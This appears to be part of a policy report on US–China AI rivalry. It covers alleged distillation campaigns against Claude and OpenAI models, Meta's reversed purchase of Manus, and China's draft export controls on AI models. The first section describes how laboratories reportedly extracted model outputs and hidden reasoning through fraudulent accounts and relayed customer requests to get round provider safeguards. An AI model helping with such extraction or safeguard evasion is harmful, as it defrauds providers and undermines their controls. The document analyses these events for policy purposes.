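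A block based on location does not affect a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore barred companies from its services, wherever they operate, if they are more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in China or another unsupported country. It argued that Beijing could compel such companies to share data with its intelligence services, and that the companies could use distillation to advance their own models. Amodei later said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue. BIS also adopted a similar ownership test for the Entity List in September 2025.

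The bans changed the legal character of later attempts to obtain Claude's outputs. A Chinese laboratory could no longer open an account under its own name, so it had to deceive Anthropic or buy the outputs from someone who had deceived it.

### Nearly 200 million exchanges

According to Just Security, OpenAI had already told a House committee that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs from American models for distillation. Anthropic made its first detailed accusation in February 2026, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* (2026) reports that Anthropic told two senators in June that Alibaba had held another 28.8 million exchanges.

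The February disclosure, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, describes some of the evidence for these attributions. In one campaign, data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of another campaign matched MiniMax's public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, that campaign switched to it within 24 hours.

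Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) contains much larger figures, which add up to about 190 million exchanges. The figures cover different periods, so the daily averages in the last column better show how intensive each campaign was.

| Developer | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 23 million | 250,000 |
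| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's total is more than five times the figure in the June letter, which covered April to June. Either the traffic grew very quickly after the letter, or Anthropic later traced more accounts to Alibaba.

An exchange is also not the same as a training example. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's replies to those customers as their own models' work, and saved exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. The totals are still far larger than DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, and Anthropic says its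 own experiments produced large gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in presenting its Chinese rivals as copyists, and it has not published the logs that would let others check its figures. But it was in a good position to see what the exchanges were for, because some of the laboratories used Claude to build their distillation tools. SenseTime, for instance, had Claude write the software and monitor training runs.

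The relaying also let Anthropic see data from people it had banned as customers. One user, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance records from cameras in Chengdu, believing that Kimi was analysing them. DeepSeek passed on data from an agency of the Russian defence ministry. Three American agencies wrote in September that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation. Even if it did, it presumably did not know about the relaying, since it is unlikely to have approved of sending such records to an American company.

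### Did Moonshot use Fable 5?

In July 2026, White House adviser Michael Kratsios made a more specific charge. He said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3, using an internal platform built for the purpose. He presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3, and AI researchers disagreed about whether the release dates left enough time for distillation, according to Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*.

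The dates rule out only part of the charge that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable 5's outputs. Fable 5 was available from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test. Fable was therefore available for a total of about 18 days before K3's release. That was too little time to pretrain a model of K3's size on Fable's answers, but enough to collect several hundred thousand of them and use them in the last stage of training, which can take days.

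The government repeated the charge on 8 September in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3, without giving an amount or a date. Their advisory wrongly lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI and Anthropic released them in August and September 2025. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources without mentioning that OpenAI publishes that model under a permissive licence, which normally allows training on its outputs.

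Anthropic's September report does not support the charge about Fable, although Anthropic would have been best placed to know. It describes Moonshot's requests as going overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of models. The only attempt on Fable it describes came from Z.ai, which wanted the model's hacking skills and gave up because of the safeguards. "Overwhelmingly" leaves room for some use of Fable, and the government may have intelligence that Anthropic lacks or cannot publish. But on the public evidence, Moonshot is much more likely to have trained on Claude's outputs in general than to have built K3 on Fable.

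Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned another kind of evidence, saying that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones (quoted in Fedasiuk, 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). This would be strong evidence if he meant statistical patterns that American developers had deliberately placed in their models' text. It would be much weaker if he meant that Chinese models sometimes call themselves Claude or ChatGPT, because a model can pick that up from the many chatbot conversations posted on the web.

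OpenAI added its own accusation on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an effort in July to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. Activity peaked on 24 and 25 July with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, and OpenAI says it had stopped the campaign by 28 July. It attributed a "core cluster" to people working on Moonshot's behalf but gave no technical evidence, and it told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information for security reasons (Johnson 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI did not give a success rate or say how many of the users had links to Moonshot. The peak came a week after K3's release, so those requests cannot explain how well the model performed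 at launch.

Moonshot told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily in July that K3's improvements came from original changes to its architecture. This may be true even if the company also distilled Claude, because a better architecture makes pretraining more efficient, while distillation mostly helps in later stages of training. In that denial, Moonshot was explaining K3's performance and did not say that it had never trained on Claude's outputs. A person with knowledge of the company told Reuters in November that defences at Anthropic and OpenAI had slowed Moonshot's development, as The Business Times reported. It would be odd for those defences to slow Moonshot if it had not been using the two companies' models.

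Moonshot has published K3's weights, so outsiders can inspect them as well as test the model's behaviour, but the weights contain no record of the training data. The Stack's *Stolen valor* reports that independent researchers have found signs that Kimi and GLM models may have drawn on hidden reasoning from American models. Establishing firmly whether K3 was trained on American models' outputs would require both the American companies' logs and Moonshot's training records, and nobody outside these companies is known to have both.

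### Beijing's reply

China's commerce ministry responded on 27 July by accusing Washington of "AI hegemonism" and threatening countermeasures. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates*. After the September advisory, a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use and accused the United States of a double standard, according to Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-owned Global Times.

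The ministry is right about the technique, but its comparison is weaker because Chinese developers often publish models under licences that permit distillation. DeepSeek did so with R1, so an American company that trains on R1's answers deceives nobody. Critics in the United States make a better argument about double standards, pointing out that Anthropic trained on pirated books and later paid $1.5 billion to settle with their authors and publishers. Fedasiuk replies that the authors could at least sue Anthropic in an American court, while no court is likely to make Moonshot pay Anthropic anything.

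### Penalties and a divided industry

In the week of Kratsios's accusation, Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for Chinese companies that stole intellectual property through covert distillation. A listing could severely restrict Moonshot's access to American chips, software and cloud services, according to The Indian Express's *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes*. It would affect chips less than this suggests, since Moonshot already needed licences for the advanced ones. Financial sanctions could go further by forbidding Americans to deal with the company at all.

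Officials also considered barring American cloud companies from doing business with the makers of Chinese open-weight models, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The Entity List mainly restricts what Americans send to a listed company, and an American cloud provider can run a copy of K3 for American customers without sending Moonshot anything. A ban on doing business could stop commercial agreements between the provider and Moonshot. The government would have to restrict the model itself to keep the provider from running weights it had downloaded for free.

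These proposals split the American industry. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, citing national security. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two companies, both then preparing to go public, would persuade the White House to protect their market position. They argued privately to officials that open models speed up innovation and help defend against cyberattacks. Nvidia's Jensen Huang made the case publicly on 24 July. Nvidia's alliance for open security tools grew from a handful of members to more than 230.

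The companies' positions matched their businesses. Nvidia sells chips for running models, and free models give more people a reason to buy those chips. Microsoft and Google rent out computing power, and Meta has published its own models' weights. Google's interests were the most conflicted, because it also sells closed models that Chinese laboratories distil. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power. OpenAI told the New York Times that open and closed models both have a role. Anthropic declined to comment.

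The administration backed off for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive. Industry lobbying was probably one reason. Another was that President Xi Jinping was due to visit in September, and industry officials expected no hard measures before then. How much each contributed is unclear.

### Punishing fraud instead of distillation

In August, Fedasiuk proposed a compromise in which the United States would sanction Chinese laboratories for industrial-scale fraud but not for distillation itself. He argues that nobody could enforce a ban on distillation, because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He also thinks many in Washington overrate distillation. In his view, DeepSeek's R1 owed its efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, so stopping distillation attacks would slow Chinese developers without halting them.

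American law gives this distinction some support. Copyright does little to help Anthropic because it requires a human author, so it does not cover a model's answers by themselves. Fedasiuk prefers trade secret law. Federal trade secret law allows reverse engineering but counts misrepresentation as an improper means of obtaining a secret, so a false identity can matter a great deal. A January 2023 act also provides for sanctions on foreigners who steal significant trade secrets from Americans. A court would still have to accept that behaviour a company sells to millions of customers can be secret. Fedasiuk argues that the secret is the pattern across millions of conversations, which no ordinary customer sees.

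Under his rule, Alibaba's reported use of thousands of fake accounts would be punishable, but Moonshot's reported use of gpt-oss-20b would not. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries that logged users' conversations. This case is harder because other people may have committed any fraud involved, and SenseTime might claim not to have known. If the government punished only the companies that opened the false accounts, laboratories would have a reason to buy transcripts from someone else. To punish every buyer, it would need to show what each one knew.

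The rule also doesn't fully match one of Fedasiuk's reasons for it. He considers national security the most persuasive ground for punishing Chinese laboratories, because their free models undercut American companies and could carry hidden flaws or help malicious users. These concerns would apply equally to a Chinese model whose developer had never used Claude. A rule against fraud would not cover that developer, so officials who mainly fear the spread of Chinese models would find it too weak. Its advantage over a penalty for being Chinese is that a laboratory can avoid punishment by changing its conduct.

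Proof is the main practical difficulty, as Fedasiuk recognises. Most of the public evidence so far comes from the companies that say they are victims. He wants CAISI, the government's centre for testing frontier models, or an equivalent independent body to develop the ability to verify an attack before the government imposes sanctions. CAISI has the technical knowledge but belongs to the Commerce Department, which would also make any Entity List decision. By this standard, Anthropic's accounts of Alibaba's and Moonshot's campaigns would be worth investigating, while the claim about Fable and K3 would need evidence that the government has not published.

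### Decisions since August

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that American developers detect suspicious use, share information about it and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The advisory carried no penalties. Altering answers could harm honest customers, because a company wrongly suspected of distillation would receive worse answers without knowing it.

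According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), by 15 October the US government had put none of the accused developers on the Entity List over distillation and had issued no comprehensive policy on it. The November rule on rented chips then hit Moonshot hard without requiring the government to prove anything about distillation.

The American developers' defences have had a more direct effect. Anthropic now blocks requests that it confidently links to distillation, makes Claude's reasoning harder to extract and can require users it finds suspicious to prove their identity. Such safeguards helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model. One of Reuters' sources said Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta, two of the companies that had opposed the penalties.

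## Manus: a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and was sold to Meta

A Chinese developer that has trouble getting American chips, models and money could try to leave China. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, did so in 2025. It moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore, shut its Chinese offices and, at the end of the year, sold itself to the American company Meta for more than $2 billion. Four months later the Chinese government ordered the parties to cancel the sale, and by September 2026 Manus was independent again.

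An agent is a program that plans and carries out multi-step tasks, such as researching a market or writing software, with little supervision. Manus built its agent around existing Western language models, as China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through* (2026) explains, so it is not a frontier developer in the strict sense. Its reliance on these models may have been one reason to leave China, since OpenAI and Anthropic refuse Chinese customers.

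### From Beijing to Singapore

A Chinese disputes lawyer, writing for the legal directory Chambers, gives the most detailed chronology. Xiao Hong, Manus's chief executive, founded a software company in Wuhan in about 2015. Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology was set up in April 2022, and engineers there developed the early version of Manus. A Singapore company with nearly the same name followed in about 2023. Manus opened to invited users on 6 March 2025. Within about two months, the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment and one of its partners joined the board.

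American investors already had to be careful with such companies. The Treasury's rule limiting investment in Chinese chips, AI and quantum technology had taken effect in January 2025, according to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), an analysis by a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe.

China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) presents the move to Singapore as a way around these limits. The timing only partly fits this explanation, because Benchmark invested before the move. The rule may not have covered Manus, since it applies only to certain AI systems and Manus ran on other companies' models. But if Manus had stayed in China, every later American investor would have had to determine whether the rule applied.

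In mid-2025 Manus moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore, laid off others and stopped serving customers in China. By December it reported 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and subscriptions worth more than $100 million a year. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*, citing the New York Times, instead reports that Manus's development teams were still in Beijing and Wuhan at the time of the sale.

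Manus announced on 29 December 2025 that it was joining Meta. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had led the negotiations himself and finished them in little more than ten days, according to 盧's *中國叫停Meta收購案後 Manus恢復獨立運營 原創始團隊繼續掌舵*. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta planned to use Manus's agents in its consumer and business products. The companies never published the price, which most reports put at just over $2 billion and some at $2.5 billion.

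### Reviews, a summons and a one-line order

On 8 January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with the rules on export control, technology transfer, outbound investment, cross-border data and mergers. The NDRC, which leads China's security reviews of foreign investment, and the antitrust regulator also looked into the sale.

In March the NDRC summoned Xiao and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, who both lived in Singapore, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of the foreign investment rules, then told them they could travel within China but not leave it, according to eWeek's *Manus Founders Blocked From Leaving China Over $2B Meta Acquisition* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

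The legal form of this restriction is unclear, though it probably made little practical difference to a founder in Beijing. The Wall Street Journal described it as guidance and not a formal exit ban, while a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said he was unaware of the matter (Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026)). In October, the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported that the authorities had lifted the exit restrictions on both men (*Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026)). Xiao was back in Singapore by 28 September, so he was unable to leave China for about six months at most.

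The NDRC announced on 27 April that it had prohibited foreign investment in the "Manus acquisition project" and ordered the parties to revoke the deal, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). The NDRC's one-sentence announcement did not name Meta or give a reason. Zhou thinks this was the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in Chinese AI under the security review rules of 2021. Meta replied that the purchase had "complied fully" with the law, the German broadcaster DW reported.

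### How a Singapore company came under Chinese law

Meta is American and the company it bought was registered in Singapore, so the NDRC had to treat the purchase as foreign investment in China to apply its investment rules.

The lawyer writing for Chambers infers the NDRC's reasoning from the statutes. China's Foreign Investment Law covers investment in China that foreigners make "directly or indirectly". The security review rules apply when a foreigner gains actual control of a business in fields such as key technologies. Engineers in China had created Manus, and the product and team stayed largely the same after the move to Singapore. Meta therefore gained control of something that had begun in China, even though it bought the shares elsewhere. On this reading, the NDRC wrote "project" rather than "company" because it was considering the technology, the people and the move together.

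The reconstruction has a gap, as its author acknowledges. The rules cover buying the shares or assets of a domestic enterprise, but the NDRC never said which domestic enterprise Meta had acquired. Xiao still held 28 per cent of the Beijing company in early 2025, but what that company owned by December is not publicly known. Security review decisions are final, so no court can settle the question.

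Export controls would have been a more obvious way to stop the technology from leaving China. Zhou suspects that Manus's algorithms and system design may have needed approval before being transferred abroad. But the entry on AI interfaces in China's export catalogue covers only those designed specifically for Chinese and the country's minority languages, and Manus was selling to foreigners. With a security review, the NDRC did not have to show that any of Manus's technology was in the catalogue. A draft rule of October 2026 would require a licence for a change of control like Manus's sale to Meta.

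Washington and Beijing therefore had different tests for whether Manus had left China. The American chip rules depend on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, which a start-up can change within months. The Chinese authorities looked at where the technology and the people came from, which relocating does not alter. A founder who left before writing any code would have a better case than Xiao, but the NDRC has published no threshold for how much Chinese origin is too much.

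The United States had used a similar approach against ByteDance. In 2020 it ordered the company to give up TikTok's American business, after reviewing a purchase ByteDance had made three years earlier. But the company ByteDance had bought was American, and TikTok had about 170 million American users. Congress published its reasons for the later law that forced a sale. Unlike Manus and Meta, ByteDance could challenge that law in court, though it lost in the Supreme Court.

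China also had practical means of enforcing the order, since two of the founders were in the country and Tencent, one of the investors that had sold to Meta, is Chinese. Manus could not count on Singapore for protection. According to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026), Singapore said the affair had broken no local law and that it respected other countries' security concerns.

### Beijing's reasons and the founders' objections

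Officials have said little about their motives. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said that China supports companies' business abroad as long as they obey Chinese law, and the Foreign Ministry said the review followed the law, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. State media were blunter, accusing Manus of going abroad to shed its Chinese origins. Before the order, Beijing called the sale a "conspiratorial" attempt to hollow out China's technology base, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

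Zhou infers four concerns: the loss of AI technology, the transfer of China-related data, the apparent attempt to escape regulation, and the benefit to an American competitor. The data concern looks weakest, because Manus had stopped serving China months before the sale and says it stores its data in the United States and Singapore. The technology was more valuable, but Manus had already taken much of it abroad. The last two concerns better explain why the NDRC insisted on reversing a finished deal, since letting it stand would have shown other founders that they could do the same.

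The Chambers article gives a sympathetic version of this argument. Start-ups in China benefit from plentiful data, relatively cheap engineers, good infrastructure and cheap electricity. If the successful ones then move abroad and sell themselves to American companies, China has helped pay to develop them but loses them once they become valuable.

Founders and investors had seen moving to Singapore as a way to deal with pressure from both governments. American rules made it hard to raise American money for an AI company in China, but a company that moved to Singapore could take that money and perhaps find an American buyer. *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* (Small, 2026) reported that the order alarmed those who had hoped to use this "Singapore-washing" model. Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, called the decision "draconian" and told CNBC that founders would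 now know that "if you start in China, you stay in China".

Their strongest complaint is that the ban was hard to predict. Before the sale, the government had not said publicly that a company would still need permission to sell itself after moving its headquarters and leaving the Chinese market. The lawyer writing for Chambers suspects that officials and the parties talked before the ban and failed to agree, because the rules allow such talks. If so, the ban would have been less of a surprise, but the talks would have begun after Meta had announced the purchase.

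### Taking the two companies apart

By April the sale was very hard to reverse. The Straits Times' *Manus weighs raising $1.3b to unwind Meta takeover*, a Bloomberg story, reports that Manus's staff had moved into Meta's Singapore offices and its executives had joined Meta's AI team. Meta had built much of the technology into its own systems, and the original investors had received their money. A person briefed on the NDRC's thinking told the Financial Times that the order was mainly a warning against similar deals and leverage before a summit between Xi and Trump. Contrary to what that reading implied, Meta did give Manus up.

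Meta began by separating data and staff. From the start of June, it barred Manus employees from its internal data systems and stopped its own employees from using Manus for internal projects, according to The Next Web (2026). In a memo, Meta told its staff to move existing Manus projects onto its own systems.

The separation affected customers in August. Manus announced in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it would delete data that certain users had generated since the day of the sale, 29 December 2025. According to its *Service Change Overview* (2026), affected users who had joined before the sale generally kept their accounts but lost every task they had created or updated since. Those who had joined later, or had changed their email address after the sale, lost the whole account. If one of these users owned a team account, the whole team lost its workspace. Manus gave partial refunds for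 the subscriptions it cancelled and locked affected users out for two days.

Users could download their files before the deletion and upload them again from 25 August, so the purpose was evidently not to destroy the information permanently. Manus may have wanted to stop holding records it had collected while Meta owned it. It said only that it had to comply with rules in "specific jurisdictions". Subscription Insider's *Manus Service Change Brings Refunds, Data Deletion and Outage* (2026) points out that Manus has not named those jurisdictions or the legal requirement, so it is unclear whether the deletion was part of the Chinese order or a response to privacy law elsewhere.

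Meta also had to get its money back. The founders first considered raising about $1 billion from outside investors and adding some of their own money, then turning Manus into a Chinese joint venture and listing it in Hong Kong. Instead, Tencent and the venture firms ZhenFund and HSG, which had sold their shares to Meta months earlier, bought Manus back for $2 billion, according to Caixin. The price Meta originally paid is not public, so it is unclear whether Meta recovered all of it.

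The sale could not be completely undone. For about five months, engineers from the two companies had worked under one owner, and Meta's staff could learn how Manus's agent divides up a task, recovers from mistakes and chooses between models. Meta can delete code and close accounts, but its engineers, who had been told to continue their Manus projects on Meta's systems, will still remember what they learned. Manus's engineers presumably learned things at Meta too. When Manus became independent on 1 September, it did not disclose how the two companies had divided their intellectual property (晓静, 2026, *Manus正式恢复独立运营，原创始团队继续领导公司*). Outsiders cannot check how much of the technology Meta still uses.

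The order therefore did more to return ownership than to keep technology from an American competitor. Meta lost the team, the brand and a business that, by one projection, would take in about $1 billion in 2026. It probably kept much of the know-how Beijing had wanted to protect.

### Who owns Manus now

Chinese investors now hold the leading position in Manus, a person close to the deal told Lianhe Zaobao. The exact stakes are not public. Xiao, Ji and the third founder, Zhang Tao, run the company again. On 8 October its parent, Butterfly Effect, announced that it had raised more than $500 million in new funding. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also invested.

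The round valued Manus at $4 billion including the new money. Without it, the valuation was just under $3.5 billion, about 75 per cent more than Tencent and its partners had paid Meta. These investors had made money on the sale to Meta and now had a large paper profit on buying the company back. The person close to the deal called the result a win for several sides. That is more plausible for the investors than for Meta or for customers who had lost their work.

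Manus has only partly returned to China. It keeps its overseas headquarters in Singapore, and in September it launched version 2.0 for customers abroad. But all 17 jobs it advertised on the day of the funding announcement were in Beijing, and it is reportedly preparing a product for the Chinese market.

### Other Chinese-founded companies

It is hard to tell how many founders have given up plans to leave, because start-ups rarely announce such decisions. The changes in Chinese policy are easier to see. Even before the April order, Beijing had barred companies including ByteDance and Moonshot from accepting American capital without approval, according to The Straits Times. IBTimes UK also names StepFun, another AI developer. American investors in a leading Chinese AI company may therefore need to satisfy both governments.

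China's securities regulator is also pushing companies that want to list in Hong Kong to do so through a Chinese company instead of an offshore holding company, according to the law firm Withers. This makes it harder to start with a foreign parent company and move the rest of the business abroad later. The campaign covers more than AI, so the Manus affair cannot be its only cause.

Zhou advises companies that still want to sell to a foreign buyer to assess, before signing, whether the deal needs a Chinese security review. The lawyer writing for Chambers recommends making key approvals a condition of closing. Such a condition would have kept Meta from paying for a company it had to give back, but Manus would still have needed Beijing's permission to sell itself, even after moving to Singapore.

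## China's draft export controls on AI models

When Chinese officials reversed Meta's purchase of Manus under investment rules, China's catalogue of export-controlled technologies barely covered modern AI. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, five in biomedicine and 12 in solar power. The additions were a draft, open for comment until 15 November, but the announcement also created a duty, effective immediately, to register exports of the same technologies.

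### Banned and licensed technologies

Companies may not export technologies that China's catalogue lists as prohibited under any circumstances, and they need a licence to export restricted ones, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University. The draft revision would add 14 bans and 26 licence requirements. Six of the bans and 17 of the licence requirements concern AI, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm.

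According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the draft would ban exports of AI that writes malicious code and keeps altering it to escape detection, high-performance agents for defence and other highly sensitive systems, and models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class of data in Chinese law. Exporters would need licences for AI that finds software vulnerabilities, for several agent techniques and for the design of certain AI and memory chips. The draft also lists voiceprint recognition and translation technology for Chinese and minority languages, if they perform well enough.

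Another entry covers methods for keeping more than 10,000 AI processors working together. The food delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat-2.0 model on 50,000 Chinese processors, according to Global Times' *China's full-stack AI ecosystem matures*, so its methods could fall under this entry. China Telecom used 8,192 Huawei processors for a recent model, which is below the threshold.

A model can also need a licence if it was trained on "important data", which Chinese regulators define broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that this rule applies even if the data itself stays in China. The draft makes an exception if important data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data (40 billion tokens in a training set of 40 trillion) and the developer meets further conditions, for instance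 that the model does not reproduce the data in its answers. It makes another exception for important data that anyone can lawfully obtain from public sources.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg story, combines this entry with the size test described below, as if a model had to meet both. Both law firms treat the two as separate, so a small model could need a licence because of its data alone.

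### Three tests for a large model

MOFCOM would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these tests:

- Its training took at least 10^26 operations (FLOP).
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten on some measure when the developer exports it.

Core technology means a model's weights, important checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for speeding up training or use. A developer could therefore need a licence to sell its training code even if it did not sell the model itself.

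The first test uses the same threshold as the repealed American rule on model weights, 10^26 FLOP. No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached it. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2×10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold.

Four Chinese models met the second test by that date: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai had all released models near or above 1 trillion parameters, but none above 2 trillion.

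A model can be huge by the second test and modest by the first because of a design called mixture of experts. The developer divides the model into many parts, and only a few of them work on any given token. A common approximation for training is

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The 6 stands for about two operations per active parameter to process a token and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. Take a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3. Suppose that 50 billion of them are active for each token and that the developer trains it on 40 trillion tokens. (These two figures are illustrative and do not come from Moonshot.) Training then takes

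6 × 5×10^10 × 4×10^13 = 1.2×10^25 FLOP.

This is about an eighth of the first threshold, and the developer would have to train the model on more than 300 trillion tokens to reach it. The model still needs a licence because it has more than 2 trillion parameters. If the model used all 2.8 trillion parameters for every token, the same training would take about 6.7×10^26 FLOP, almost seven times the first threshold.

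The parameter test therefore matters most for Chinese developers at present, since the chip shortage pushes them towards sparse models of this kind. ChinaTalk argues that developers could avoid the test by keeping their models just under 2 trillion parameters. Doing so may come to put a developer at a disadvantage, as Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, and Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion. MOFCOM has promised to remove technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated, but it would have to raise this threshold quickly to keep it from covering every new flagship model.

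No one can give a definite list of models that meet the top-ten test, because the draft does not name a ranking body and existing rankings often disagree. The draft mentions overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide number of calls, safety, training efficiency and "others". As ChinaTalk reads it, a top-ten place on a single narrow measure might be enough, so a cheap and popular model could need a licence because so many people use it, even if it is not especially capable.

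Developers will find this test the hardest to plan around. They know a model's size before they train it and can estimate the computing power, but its rank depends on what competitors release. A Chinese model in tenth place could no longer need a licence because OpenAI had released a better one the day before.

### What counts as an export

MOFCOM's answer depends on whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it, as 谢 and 黄 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. For a model that meets one of the three tests, this criterion gives the following results.

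| How people abroad get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API (a connection for other software), a website or an app | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version on their own device | Outside the controls |
| From foreign servers that the Chinese developer owns | An export, for which an automatic licence may be available |
| By receiving unpublished weights to run themselves | An export that needs a licence |
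| By downloading newly published weights | An export with an automatic licence |
| By downloading weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

MOFCOM's draft excludes hosted access, so nobody has to decide whether an answer in a chat window is an export. That question cast serious doubt on the legality of the June order against Anthropic.

The location of the servers still matters. A company that serves European customers from Hangzhou exports nothing, but to serve them faster from Singapore it must send the weights there. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that sending them is an export even if the company owns the servers and gives no one else access to the weights. MOFCOM offers the easier licence for servers that the developer owns, but American export controls make it hard for a Chinese company to own advanced chips anywhere.

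The draft is less clear about training abroad. If Moonshot trains a model in a rented data centre in Thailand, the weights are created outside China, so they are never exported from it. But Moonshot has to send its training code there, and the draft counts source code as core technology. MOFCOM offers automatic licences for "joint research" with foreign resources, but it is unclear whether renting a foreign company's computers qualifies.

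The ministry has also not defined a lightweight version, so a developer cannot tell how far it must shrink a model before foreigners may run it on their own machines without a licence. The exclusion for APIs and apps refers only to restricted models. The ban on models trained on core data refers to models that provide services, so the developer of such a model cannot assume it may offer the model to foreigners online.

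The draft exempts technology already in the public domain through open release or academic papers, and by Akin's account this applies to every AI entry, including the bans. As OhmyNews' *중국, AI 모델·에이전트 기술 수출 제한한다* explains, a new open-weight release counts as an export, but the developer would get an automatic licence. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the ministry as saying that such exports could go ahead upon registration.

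Anyone abroad can therefore keep using Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot has published. The weights do not reveal how Moonshot prepared its training data or what code it used. Moonshot would need a licence to share that code with a foreign partner.

### The duty to register

Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before they export any of the 40 technologies, including those that MOFCOM wants to ban. They must also register exports that had started but were not complete on that day. etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) lists what sets off the duty:

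- transferring ownership of the technology abroad;
- licensing technology in China for use abroad;
- a change that puts the owner of technology in China, or whoever actually controls it, in foreign hands;
- any other case that MOFCOM specifies.

An exporter registers, rather than applying for a licence, by reporting who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price. The exporter must decide for itself whether its technology is on the control list, which is difficult for a model that may be in the top ten on some rankings but not others. The form also covers exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk suspects means open releases and code shared within a corporate group.

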